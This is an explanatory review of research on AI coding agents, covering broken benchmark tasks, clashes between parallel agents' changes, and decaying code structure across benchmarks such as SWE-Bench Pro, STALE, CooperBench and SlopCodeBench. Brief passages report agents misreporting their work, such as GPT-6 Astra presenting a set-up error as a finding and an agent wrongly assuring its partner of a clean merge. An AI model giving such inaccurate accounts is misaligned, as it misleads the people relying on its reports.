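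OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined how often this happens in SWE-Bench Pro. That benchmark has longer, more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had previously recommended it as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also judged each task independently, and their review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

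Some tests were too strict, requiring details the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that an agent could not reasonably have guessed, or pointed it towards the wrong behaviour. In other tasks, the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults in the other tasks.

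If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. A model that passes 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have guessed an unstated detail correctly, or an incomplete solution may have passed the tests. Passes like these count toward the score just as properly solved tasks do.

A failed test therefore doesn't by itself show that a change fits badly with the rest of the code. For the same reason, METR's assumption about failed patches may not hold on other benchmarks. METR found few good patches among the failures on SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for unfair tests, but the result might well have been different on SWE-Bench Pro.

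### High benchmark scores and real work

Even if every task in a benchmark were sound, a high score would not mean that a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

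*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round, in which a model's score was the share of the criteria for human work that its output met. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria they met may also have been the easier ones.

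These tasks included graphic design, research planning and short articles, so the results provide little direct evidence about software. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The comparison is also small. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two can noticeably change an average.

A single index can also hide differences between skills. Lee broke down the index for the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A team choosing a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software score.

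Hand grading can also reveal when the parts of a piece of work don't fit together. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran and the write-up described its results, but the conclusion depended on a mistake in the set-up.

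## Changes that work alone and fail when combined

Some researchers have tested whether two acceptable patches work together, which METR did not do. They have agents make separate changes to the same program, then merge the changes and check whether the result works.

### An outdated price

The shop that charges yesterday's price is a typical case, and *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a small version of it. A program reads prices directly from a database. Two agents start from the same version of the program, and neither can see the other's work.

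- Change A adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price the program has looked up. It also alters the existing function for updating a price, so that every update deletes the old copy.
- Change B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

Suppose a customer looks at an item that costs $100, and the program stores that price in the cache. The shop then uses the bulk update to cut the price to $80. The update changes the price in the database but doesn't delete the cached copy, so the next customer still sees $100.

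Each change is correct for the program its agent started from. The rule that every update must clear the cached price did not exist when the second agent began, and the first agent had no bulk update to apply it to. The agents edited different lines, so their changes merge without conflict.

To count failures like this, researchers can compare three versions of the program:

interference = |F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

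F_A is the set of tests that fail with only change A applied, F_B is the set that fail with only change B, and F_merged is the set that fail with both. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, the backslash removes one set's members from another, and the vertical bars count what is left. If test 3 fails with A alone, test 7 fails with B alone, and tests 3, 7, 9 and 12 fail with both, the interference is 2, because tests 9 and 12 fail only when the changes are combined. A single mistake might cause both failures, and a clash that no test covers adds nothing to the count.

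All three versions must be run on the same tests. Xia and colleagues initially ran only a task's own tests on each separate change, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged program. With that setup, if change B alone breaks one of task A's tests, the failure first shows up after the merge and looks like interference. Running every test on every version puts the failure in F_B, and the formula removes it. The researchers also had to discard agents' edits to the test files. After these corrections, nearly all the apparent interference in their sample of real pull requests disappeared.

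The formula can also miss real interference. A test that calls the bulk update fails with change A alone because A's version has no bulk update, so the formula excludes the test. To catch the outdated price, a test must use only features that exist in every version. If the shop already had a command for importing a price list, and change B only made it faster by writing directly to the database, a test could read a price, import a new list and read the price again. That test would pass with either change alone and fail with both.

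### Three kinds of test on Django

Xia and colleagues' benchmark, STALE, is based mostly on Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its three parts range from real pull requests to entirely artificial changes.

The researchers started with 685 real pull requests that Django had merged and formed 4,262 pairs that shared at least one edited file. They kept the 417 pairs that could start from the same version of the code and whose human-written patches merged cleanly. Agents did the two tasks in each pair separately. Interference appeared in 1 of 834 runs, where a single test failed. GPT-5.5 produced none in 72 runs on the most closely connected pairs.

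For the artificial changes, the researchers added four small helper functions to Django and asked an agent to write code that called them. Meanwhile, a script renamed some of the helpers, made some require an extra input, or changed the form of their output. After the merge, the agent's code failed in every trial on every helper that had been renamed or given an extra input. An agent that saw the finished changes before it started had no failures of these two kinds.

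The remaining part applied the same three kinds of scripted change to 12 helpers that Django already had. One of them, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. While the script renamed it, GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then called `phone2numeric` by its old name. The new function worked alone and the two changes merged without conflicts, but the combined program stopped with an error because the old name no longer existed. Failures like this occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

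Neither 1 in 834 nor 97% is an estimate of how often interference happens in daily work. The low figure comes from changes that people had already reviewed and merged. If two of them clashed at first, somebody had probably adjusted one to suit the other, so the agents received tasks that were known to be compatible. The researchers also rejected pairs whose human-written patches conflicted as text, about 36% of candidates in one batch, and those pairs may be more likely than others to clash in hidden ways. If they applied the formula as written, it would also have excluded most tests of new features, because those tests fail whenever only the other change is present.

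The high failure rate comes from changes that the researchers designed to break something. They told an agent to use a particular helper and renamed that helper without telling the agent. No programmer could guess the new name, so one would expect a failure rate near 100%. The experiment does show that this failure can happen in real code, even after a clean merge. Xia and colleagues point out that measuring how often it happens would require records of agents working in parallel, from before anyone had reviewed or repaired the results.

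### Two agents compared with one

Agents working in parallel can often message each other, which might help them avoid such clashes. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with features that overlap but can coexist. Eight of the researchers wrote features for 12 open-source libraries, with tests and a combined solution for each set of features to prove they could work together. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents started from the same code and each built one feature in a separate workspace. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran both features' tests. For comparison, they also gave both features to one agent.

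GPT-5 completed 315 tasks when one agent did all the work and 183 when two agents shared it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 with one agent and 168 with two. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. We would expect some decline if every agent's feature has to work. But if each feature had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57% of the three-agent teams and 47% of the four-agent teams would have succeeded. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents were also interfering with each other's work.

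One of these failures occurred in Outlines, a library for controlling the output of language models. One agent added functions called `register_filter` and `unregister_filter`. The other agent rewrote a class in the same file and assured its partner that their changes should merge cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the first agent's functions were missing from the merged file, so the tests failed with an error when they tried to import `register_filter`.

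Such cases explain only part of the drop in CooperBench. Even the human-written solutions conflict as text in 77% of the tasks, so visible conflicts probably explain much of the drop.

The CooperBench agents at least knew they had a partner. In a large company, two people may give agents related requests without knowing about each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of requests like this, starting from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. There are two types:

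- In 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must agree on an interface. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, in which each entry has a label.
- In 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that don't combine automatically. For example, one person wants a sort to ignore capital letters and another wants it to run in descending order. A single solution can satisfy both people, but it has to be written with both requests in mind.

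The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests, for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
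| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

The researchers also ran three open-weight models, each with two agent programs, on all 155 pairs. On contradictory pairs, average success fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents. On complementary pairs, it fell from 72% to 53%.

Two parallel agents still did much worse than one when they could run the tests beforehand. A single Claude agent with access to the tests solved 98% of the contradictory pairs. Two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%. Passing its own tests is little help to an agent when the other agent has changed the code those tests depend on.

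The two types of pair tend to fail in different ways, and the contradictory failures are easier to notice. In 58% of the contradictory failures across the parallel arrangements, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two worked. Almost all of these (98%) produced a merge conflict, so the version-control tool would have stopped and reported them. Among the complementary failures, 53% merged successfully and then failed because the two halves disagreed about a name, an input or the form of some data. These are closer to the outdated price. The fall from 62% to 16% is larger than the fall from 86% to 57%, but a team would see most of the failures behind it.

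Mediratta and colleagues do not present their rates as estimates of how common such clashes are. They selected pairs of requests that require coordination and discarded contradictory pairs whose separate solutions worked when merged. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, generated 128 of the 155 pairs, so the requests may not resemble those that real colleagues make.

### When messages help

An accurate message about the other change can prevent most of the failures in STALE. Xia and colleagues gave agents a short description of the scripted change, such as the old and new names of a helper. On the artificial helpers, this cut the average number of failures per run from 2.50 to 0.04. On the real Django helpers, it prevented failure in 89 of 108 runs, or 82%. Many of the remaining failures came from helpers that now required an extra input. The agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which conflicted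 with the scripted edit and so produced a visible failure.

These messages were complete and correct because the researchers generated them from finished changes. Agents working at the same time have to describe code they are still writing. In CooperBench, agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not raise the success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on about 28% of tasks with or without messages.

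Khatua and colleagues describe a task in Jinja, a library for generating web pages, in which two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit which part rather than what the code should do. The first agent correctly planned to ignore capitalization by default. The second reported the opposite default in a status message, and neither caught the discrepancy.

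Newer agents seem to choose more useful topics to discuss but still make poor use of the answers. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, most conversations between Claude agents were about the code that both requests affected. The agents reached a specific agreement in 59% of cases where the requests contradicted each other and 74% where they complemented each other. However, about a third of the messages were never read, and agents read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time an agent reads a message, it may already have built on a wrong assumption. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other.

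Giving each agent the other's request and telling them to solve both together helped much more. Success rose to 56% on contradictory pairs and 83% on complementary ones, close to what a single agent achieved. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents put one of them in charge of the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew. On contradictory pairs, the two agents used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent, weighted by price, which removed much of the benefit of adding a second agent.

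When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code instead of working in parallel, success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% to 54%, with about the same token use. The second agent still overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of these handoffs. Showing it the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. Transcripts suggest that agents shown the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

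### When a shared specification helps

A team could avoid some of this discussion by writing down the important decisions before the agents start. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much detail such a specification needs. He used 51 tasks, each of which was to write a Python class, which combines data with the functions that work on it. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote half the functions, so they had to store the shared data in the same form. But he instructed one to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, and neither could see the code that sets up the data. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class with that code visible and no such instruction.

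The table gives the average share of tests that the finished class passed.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

More detailed descriptions helped both, but the gap between them stayed at around 30 points. A description that included adding an item to the `job_listings` list specified how to store the data, while "Publish positions" left each agent to follow its own preference.

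Part of the gap arose because only the single agent could see the code that sets up the data. In a follow-up, Chacón Sartori showed that code to all the agents. With full descriptions, the two agents passed 71% of tests and the single agent 88%. He takes the remaining gap as evidence that coordination is difficult even when agents have the same information. But the two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the gap would be without those instructions.

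He also tried to repair the damage afterwards. Two agents, given only names and inputs, wrote incompatible halves of a class, and another agent had to combine them. The halves passed none of the tests when joined directly. The merging agent reached 53% with the same bare specification, and a list of the conflicts between the halves did not improve this. With the full specification it reached 89%, the same as a single agent writing the class from the start. Adding the list of conflicts to the full specification lowered the result to 82%.

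Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from the failure. This is true of his experiment, but the agent that recovered had both halves as well as the full specification, so it could write whatever was needed to make the class work. In effect, one agent redid the whole job. Agents working separately reached 58% with the full specification and 71% when they could also see how the data was set up, and these figures are a better guide to what agents can do when they keep working separately.

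### One agent in charge of the others

One agent can also supply the shared decisions by planning the work and handing parts of it to others. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, both offer this. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared this approach with a single agent on tasks that involve building a complete program or library. On randomly chosen tasks, delegating raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

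The result was much better than in CooperBench, where dividing the work greatly reduced success. This study used newer models, its agents shared one workspace, and its main agent knew the whole task. It suggests that parallel work need not make a program worse, although the improvement was expensive.

Parts written by different agents still did not always fit together. In an extra test, agents built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a helper. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that this version failed but a single agent's version passed.

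In long runs, agents also made edits to code that every input passes through, which caused the program to reject valid input. While building a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, the main agent added a check that rejected a piece of text followed by a line break, a form that every line importing another file has. The agent ran 27 tests afterwards, but all of them used one-line programs. In 14 of 15 such cases in the multi-agent runs, the agents tested their edit without trying any input that it had broken.

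Single agents also made this kind of mistake. It accounted for 15 of the 27 single-agent breaks that Lyu and colleagues could explain, compared with 15 of the 22 multi-agent breaks they could explain. But breaks were more frequent and more severe with several agents. Two of 30 long multi-agent runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

### Merge conflicts on GitHub

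These experiments all used tasks that researchers had selected or written. Evidence from ordinary projects is mostly about text conflicts, because anyone with the code can repeat a merge without building the program or running its tests.

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by agents between December 2024 and July 2025 and found that 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. When they repeated the merges for 716 pairs, 41.7% of pairs from different agents, such as Codex and Cursor, had text conflicts, compared with 19.8% of pairs from the same agent.

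Different agents may appear to clash more because the projects that use several agents are more prone to conflicts, rather than because the agents have different habits. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared same-agent and different-agent pairs within the same 60 projects. The conflict rates were 28.3% for same-agent pairs and 43.3% for different-agent pairs, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.078). They no longer claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts. Different-agent pairs were also rare, at 0.5% of all simultaneous pairs.

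*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found text conflicts with the main version of the code in 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests by agents. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and almost 30% for changes of around 25 lines. The data include only unmerged pull requests, some of which may have been abandoned because of a conflict, so the rate could be higher than for agents' pull requests in general.

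These rates cannot be converted into a rate of hidden failures, because a project could have many text conflicts and little interference, or the reverse. A text conflict depends on where two edits are, while interference depends on what the code does. Two agents that add different lines at the same place in a list of instructions will cause a text conflict, even if both lines are correct. The outdated price is an example of interference without a text conflict.

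CooperBench gives some experimental support for treating text conflicts and incompatible features as separate problems, since messages between agents reduced text conflicts without raising the success rate. If a team sees fewer merge conflicts after improving communication between its agents, that does not necessarily mean the merged features work together any better.

Checking whether changes edit the same files is not a reliable substitute either. Subramanian and colleagues examined 577,045 pairs of simultaneous pull requests and found that only 7.4% edited a shared file. But among 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 80% shared no files. Some of those pairs may be two attempts at the same job in different places, like the shop's discount codes and vouchers. Searching for shared files or text conflicts would miss them.

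### How the number of pairs grows

Even if any two changes are unlikely to interfere with each other, a busy project has many pairs that could. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k parallel changes, so 50 changes make 1,225 pairs.

Suppose each pair of changes has a 0.1% chance of interfering, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 1,225 pairs interferes is 0.999^1,225, or about 29%, so the chance that at least one does is about 71%.

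| Parallel changes | Pairs | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 71% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.01%, the chance with 50 changes is 12%. STALE's result of 1 in 834 is close to 0.1% but doesn't support the assumption, because it comes from reviewed changes to one project, and every pair edited a common file.

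The pairs also probably don't interfere independently of one another. A change to code that the whole program uses, such as the price function, could clash with ten other changes at once, while most changes clash with none. If interfering pairs always came in groups of ten, the team would have trouble less often but more of it each time. The expected number of interfering pairs among 50 changes would still be about 1.2, but the chance of having any would fall from 71% to roughly 12%.

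Teams can also reduce the number of parallel pairs by merging in batches. If they merge 50 changes in five batches of ten, and the agents in each batch start from the merged result of the previous one, only 5 × 45 = 225 pairs are written in parallel. On the same assumptions, the chance of interference among those pairs falls to about 20%. The other 1,000 pairs still carry some risk, because an agent can break earlier code even when it can see that code, as the handoffs in the study by Mediratta and colleagues showed.

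Counting pairs may also understate the problem. Xia and colleagues note that some failures might appear only when three or more changes are combined, even though every pair of them works together. Fifty changes contain 19,600 possible groups of three. Neither STALE nor the study by Mediratta and colleagues tested more than two changes at a time.

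## How structure decays when an agent extends its own code

A team can avoid clashes between parallel agents by giving all the work to one agent, one request at a time, so that each change starts from the finished result of the last. But the agent still has to fit each new feature into a program it designed before it knew what would come next, and the quickest way to do that is often to patch the existing code.

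### How a patch creates a second rule

Doernenburg (2026) describes a small case in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*. CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether a project's automatic builds are passing, already worked with GitHub, and he wanted it to work with GitLab, a similar site. A request to either site can include a token, a piece of text that proves who is asking, but public information doesn't need one. CCMenu's existing code therefore treats the token as optional and represents a missing one by the special value `nil`.

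The agent wrote GitLab functions that always required a token. This caused no problem until the next step, when the agent wrote a screen that had no token to supply and the compiler rejected the call. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which fixed it by passing an empty string whenever the token was missing. The program now compiled and worked, but it had two ways of representing a missing token, `nil` and an empty string. If someone later changes the GitLab functions to skip a step when the token is `nil`, they will never skip it, because they receive an empty string instead. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to the functions' declarations.

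The agent also wrote new code for building web addresses, although CCMenu already had functions for this. Some of the copies lacked an option that developers use for testing. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) points out that with such copies, a developer may fix a bug in the original and miss the duplicate.

An early design choice can also look fine until a new request arrives. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a project whose scoring rules were repeated in many places in the code. The developer had proposed defining them once, but the AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering. The copies caused no visible trouble while the software had only one way of grading. Once it had more than one, every change to the rules had to be made in every copy. The assistant's advice may have been reasonable for the program as it stood, which is why this sort of mistake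 is hard to catch at the time.

### A code searcher in five stages

These are single accounts, and in both a developer was paying attention. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests what happens when agents extend their own code with nobody correcting them. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its earlier code to meet new requirements, without knowing what later checkpoints will require.

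One problem is to build a tool that searches source code:

- Stage 1 covers Python files. The user supplies rules, each of which is either an exact piece of text or a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns.
- Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and lets each rule name the languages it applies to.
- Stage 3 adds rules that match the structure of code. The rule `print($X)`, for example, finds every call to `print`, whatever is inside the brackets.
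- Stages 4 and 5 add automatic fixes, including what to do when two fixes overlap, and more languages such as Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first two stages by treating every file as plain text. Stage 3 requires the program to work out how the code is structured, so the agent must either reorganise the search around separate kinds of rule or add another branch to its existing function. In one solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by stage 5 and contained nearly all of the program's branching.

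The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses its own design. Hidden tests then run the finished program. *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which supports the project, gives three scores. The scores below are for GPT-5.5, which had the best strict score of the 15 models in the original evaluation.

| Score | Tests that must pass | Checkpoints passed |
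|---|---|---|
| Strict | This checkpoint's and all earlier ones' | 29 (14.8%) |
| Isolated | This checkpoint's only | 55 (28.1%) |
| Core | This checkpoint's basic tests only | 131 (66.8%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on core tests, at 67.3%. None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish.

The difference between the strict and isolated scores is the most relevant to coherence. At 26 checkpoints, GPT-5.5's new features passed all their tests but the program did not meet all the earlier requirements. The agent may have broken some old features while adding new ones, and others may never have worked, but the scores don't distinguish between these cases. The strict score is also harsh, because one failed test fails the whole checkpoint.

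### Measuring erosion

The benchmark also measures how the code changes between checkpoints. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each extra `if` or loop typically adds 1. Each function then gets a mass, where SLOC is its number of lines of source code:

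mass = CC × √SLOC

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Apply a discount | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Check out | 20 | 100 | 200 |

Only the checkout function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/241, or 0.83.

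The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as converting data to text and immediately converting it back.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some increase in that number is natural as a program gains features, but erosion is a share, so it doesn't have to rise with size. Most of the extra verbosity came from copying. Duplication grew by 96% over a run, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more common per line.

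Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge shows how this happens. Forge is a command-line program whose `main` function reads the options a user types. At the first checkpoint, `main` used a standard Python library to do this and had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, and `main` had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The loop handled seven options, each with one branch for the form `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`, so a change to how the program treats options might require edits in 14 places.

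### Comparison with human projects

The benchmark's researchers took the same measurements on 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, using up to 30 commits from each project's history. The human repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories they could track and in 77% of the agents' runs. It also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code.

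The difference in speed is hard to interpret, because a checkpoint adds a batch of requirements, while a commit may change one line. Nobody asked people to solve the same 36 problems either, so part of the difference in levels could come from the kind of program. High erosion evidently doesn't stop a project from succeeding. The most popular repositories, with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, averaged 0.37, slightly more than the hobby projects. SciPy, a widely used scientific library, scored 0.44.

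### Newer models

By late November 2026, the leaderboard included several newer models. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
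| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

Core scores have improved, but strict scores and erosion have barely changed. The strict scores in the table range from 25 to 32 checkpoints out of 196, so chance may explain much of the models' ranking. Both models shown at two effort settings had less erosion at the higher setting, but only one had a higher strict score.

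### Asking for cleaner code

The benchmark's experiments with prompts predate every model in the table except GPT-5.5. In those experiments, the researchers told three GPT models to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and similar faults. Average erosion fell by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, but the code mostly kept deteriorating at about the same rate from its better starting point. The strict score also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

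Agents can keep erosion down if they are shown where it is. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), agents received general advice on readable code along with measurements of their own work. After each change, a tool measured the functions the agent had just edited and listed those with a complexity above 6. A comparison group received the same advice at the same moments, but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's erosion was 0.70 with advice alone and below 0.01 with the list. The other three models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, also ended close to zero.

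Some of this improvement came from splitting functions. In the shop example, splitting the checkout function into three parts, each with a complexity below 10, would reduce erosion from 0.83 to 0 without removing any branches. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion, counting each helper function used only once as part of the code that called it. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained. Splitting can still make code easier to follow. The researchers examined 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a developer could test separately.

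The programs did not work any better. Agents given the complexity list and a report on untested lines passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests on SlopCodeBench (95% interval: 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more). Chapados and colleagues note that agents already pass most of the individual tests on this benchmark, and they expect simpler structure to help in larger programs that agents extend for longer. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

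### Cursor in open-source projects

SlopCodeBench doesn't include human developers, who might stop much of the decay by reading the code. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the appearance of a Cursor settings file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

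| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from a code analysis tool | +30% |
| Total complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |

The gain in speed was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, but after that neither commits nor lines added were clearly above normal. The increases in complexity and warnings were still present six months after adoption.

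A larger codebase has more total complexity. When the researchers included each codebase's growth in their model, they attributed a rise of about 9% in complexity to Cursor itself and found no clear rise in warnings from it. Most of the deterioration therefore seems to come from producing more code, and a team that wrote as much by hand might see similar deterioration.

Extra complexity also seemed to slow later work. He and colleagues estimate that the number of lines added in the following month varies with complexity to the power of −0.718. A 42% rise in complexity would therefore reduce the lines added by about 22% (1.42^-0.718 ≈ 0.78). That is too small to explain why the speed gain disappeared, since cancelling it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity. The researchers suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

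These results describe early agents in mostly small projects, half of which had three contributors or fewer. Cursor introduced its full agent features in November 2024, partway through the period. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a person guided Cursor feature by feature to build ten larger programs, averaging about 17,000 lines. The researchers scored the programs at 91% for working as intended, but one analysis tool found 3,193 design issues in them, about one for every 53 lines. Duplicated code was among the most common kinds. The study had no human-written programs for comparison, so it can't show whether this is unusual.

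### If agents also do the maintenance

The decay may hardly matter if agents also maintain the code. Programmers worry about complexity mainly because people have to read the code, and an agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, explain it and rewrite it on request.

*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) describes this in economic terms. Technical debt is the extra future work that a shortcut creates. Agents reduce the work of cleaning up a shortcut, so it makes sense for a team to do it sooner. But agents also make shortcuts easier to take, and the paper predicts that teams will take more of them without working out which are dangerous.

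The most direct test of the argument comes from SonarSource, a company that sells code analysis. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared a clean and a messy version of each of six programs, both of which behaved the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same 33 tasks on both versions, ten times each. Its success rate was about the same on both, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

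This supports the argument, even though it goes against the company's commercial interest. Messy code hindered this agent only slightly. But the two versions of each program shared an architecture and differed in features such as long functions, dead code and copied logic. Each task was also a single change, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent builds on its own messy code for months.

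The saving can be much larger in extreme cases. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes an application of about 150,000 lines, written entirely by agents, in which one file had reached 17,000 lines. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) reports that reorganising that file reduced the input tokens for the same later change by 83%. Messy code may also be riskier to reorganise. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI tools broke code less often when they reorganised healthy code.

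Relying on agents for maintenance creates its own problems. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer explains that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, they have the AI fix it and then run the existing tests. The developers still don't understand the program any better, and the tests check only the rules someone wrote tests for. *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* adds that a team that stops using agents loses their speed but keeps the code that takes a lot of work to maintain.

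A bolder version of the argument is that teams should stop maintaining old code and have agents write a replacement whenever requirements change. In one example Treude discusses, a company had agents replace 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. In another, a smaller experiment, a researcher deleted a 239-line part of a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from written records. All three versions passed all 37 checks, but the records and checks came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the deleted code.

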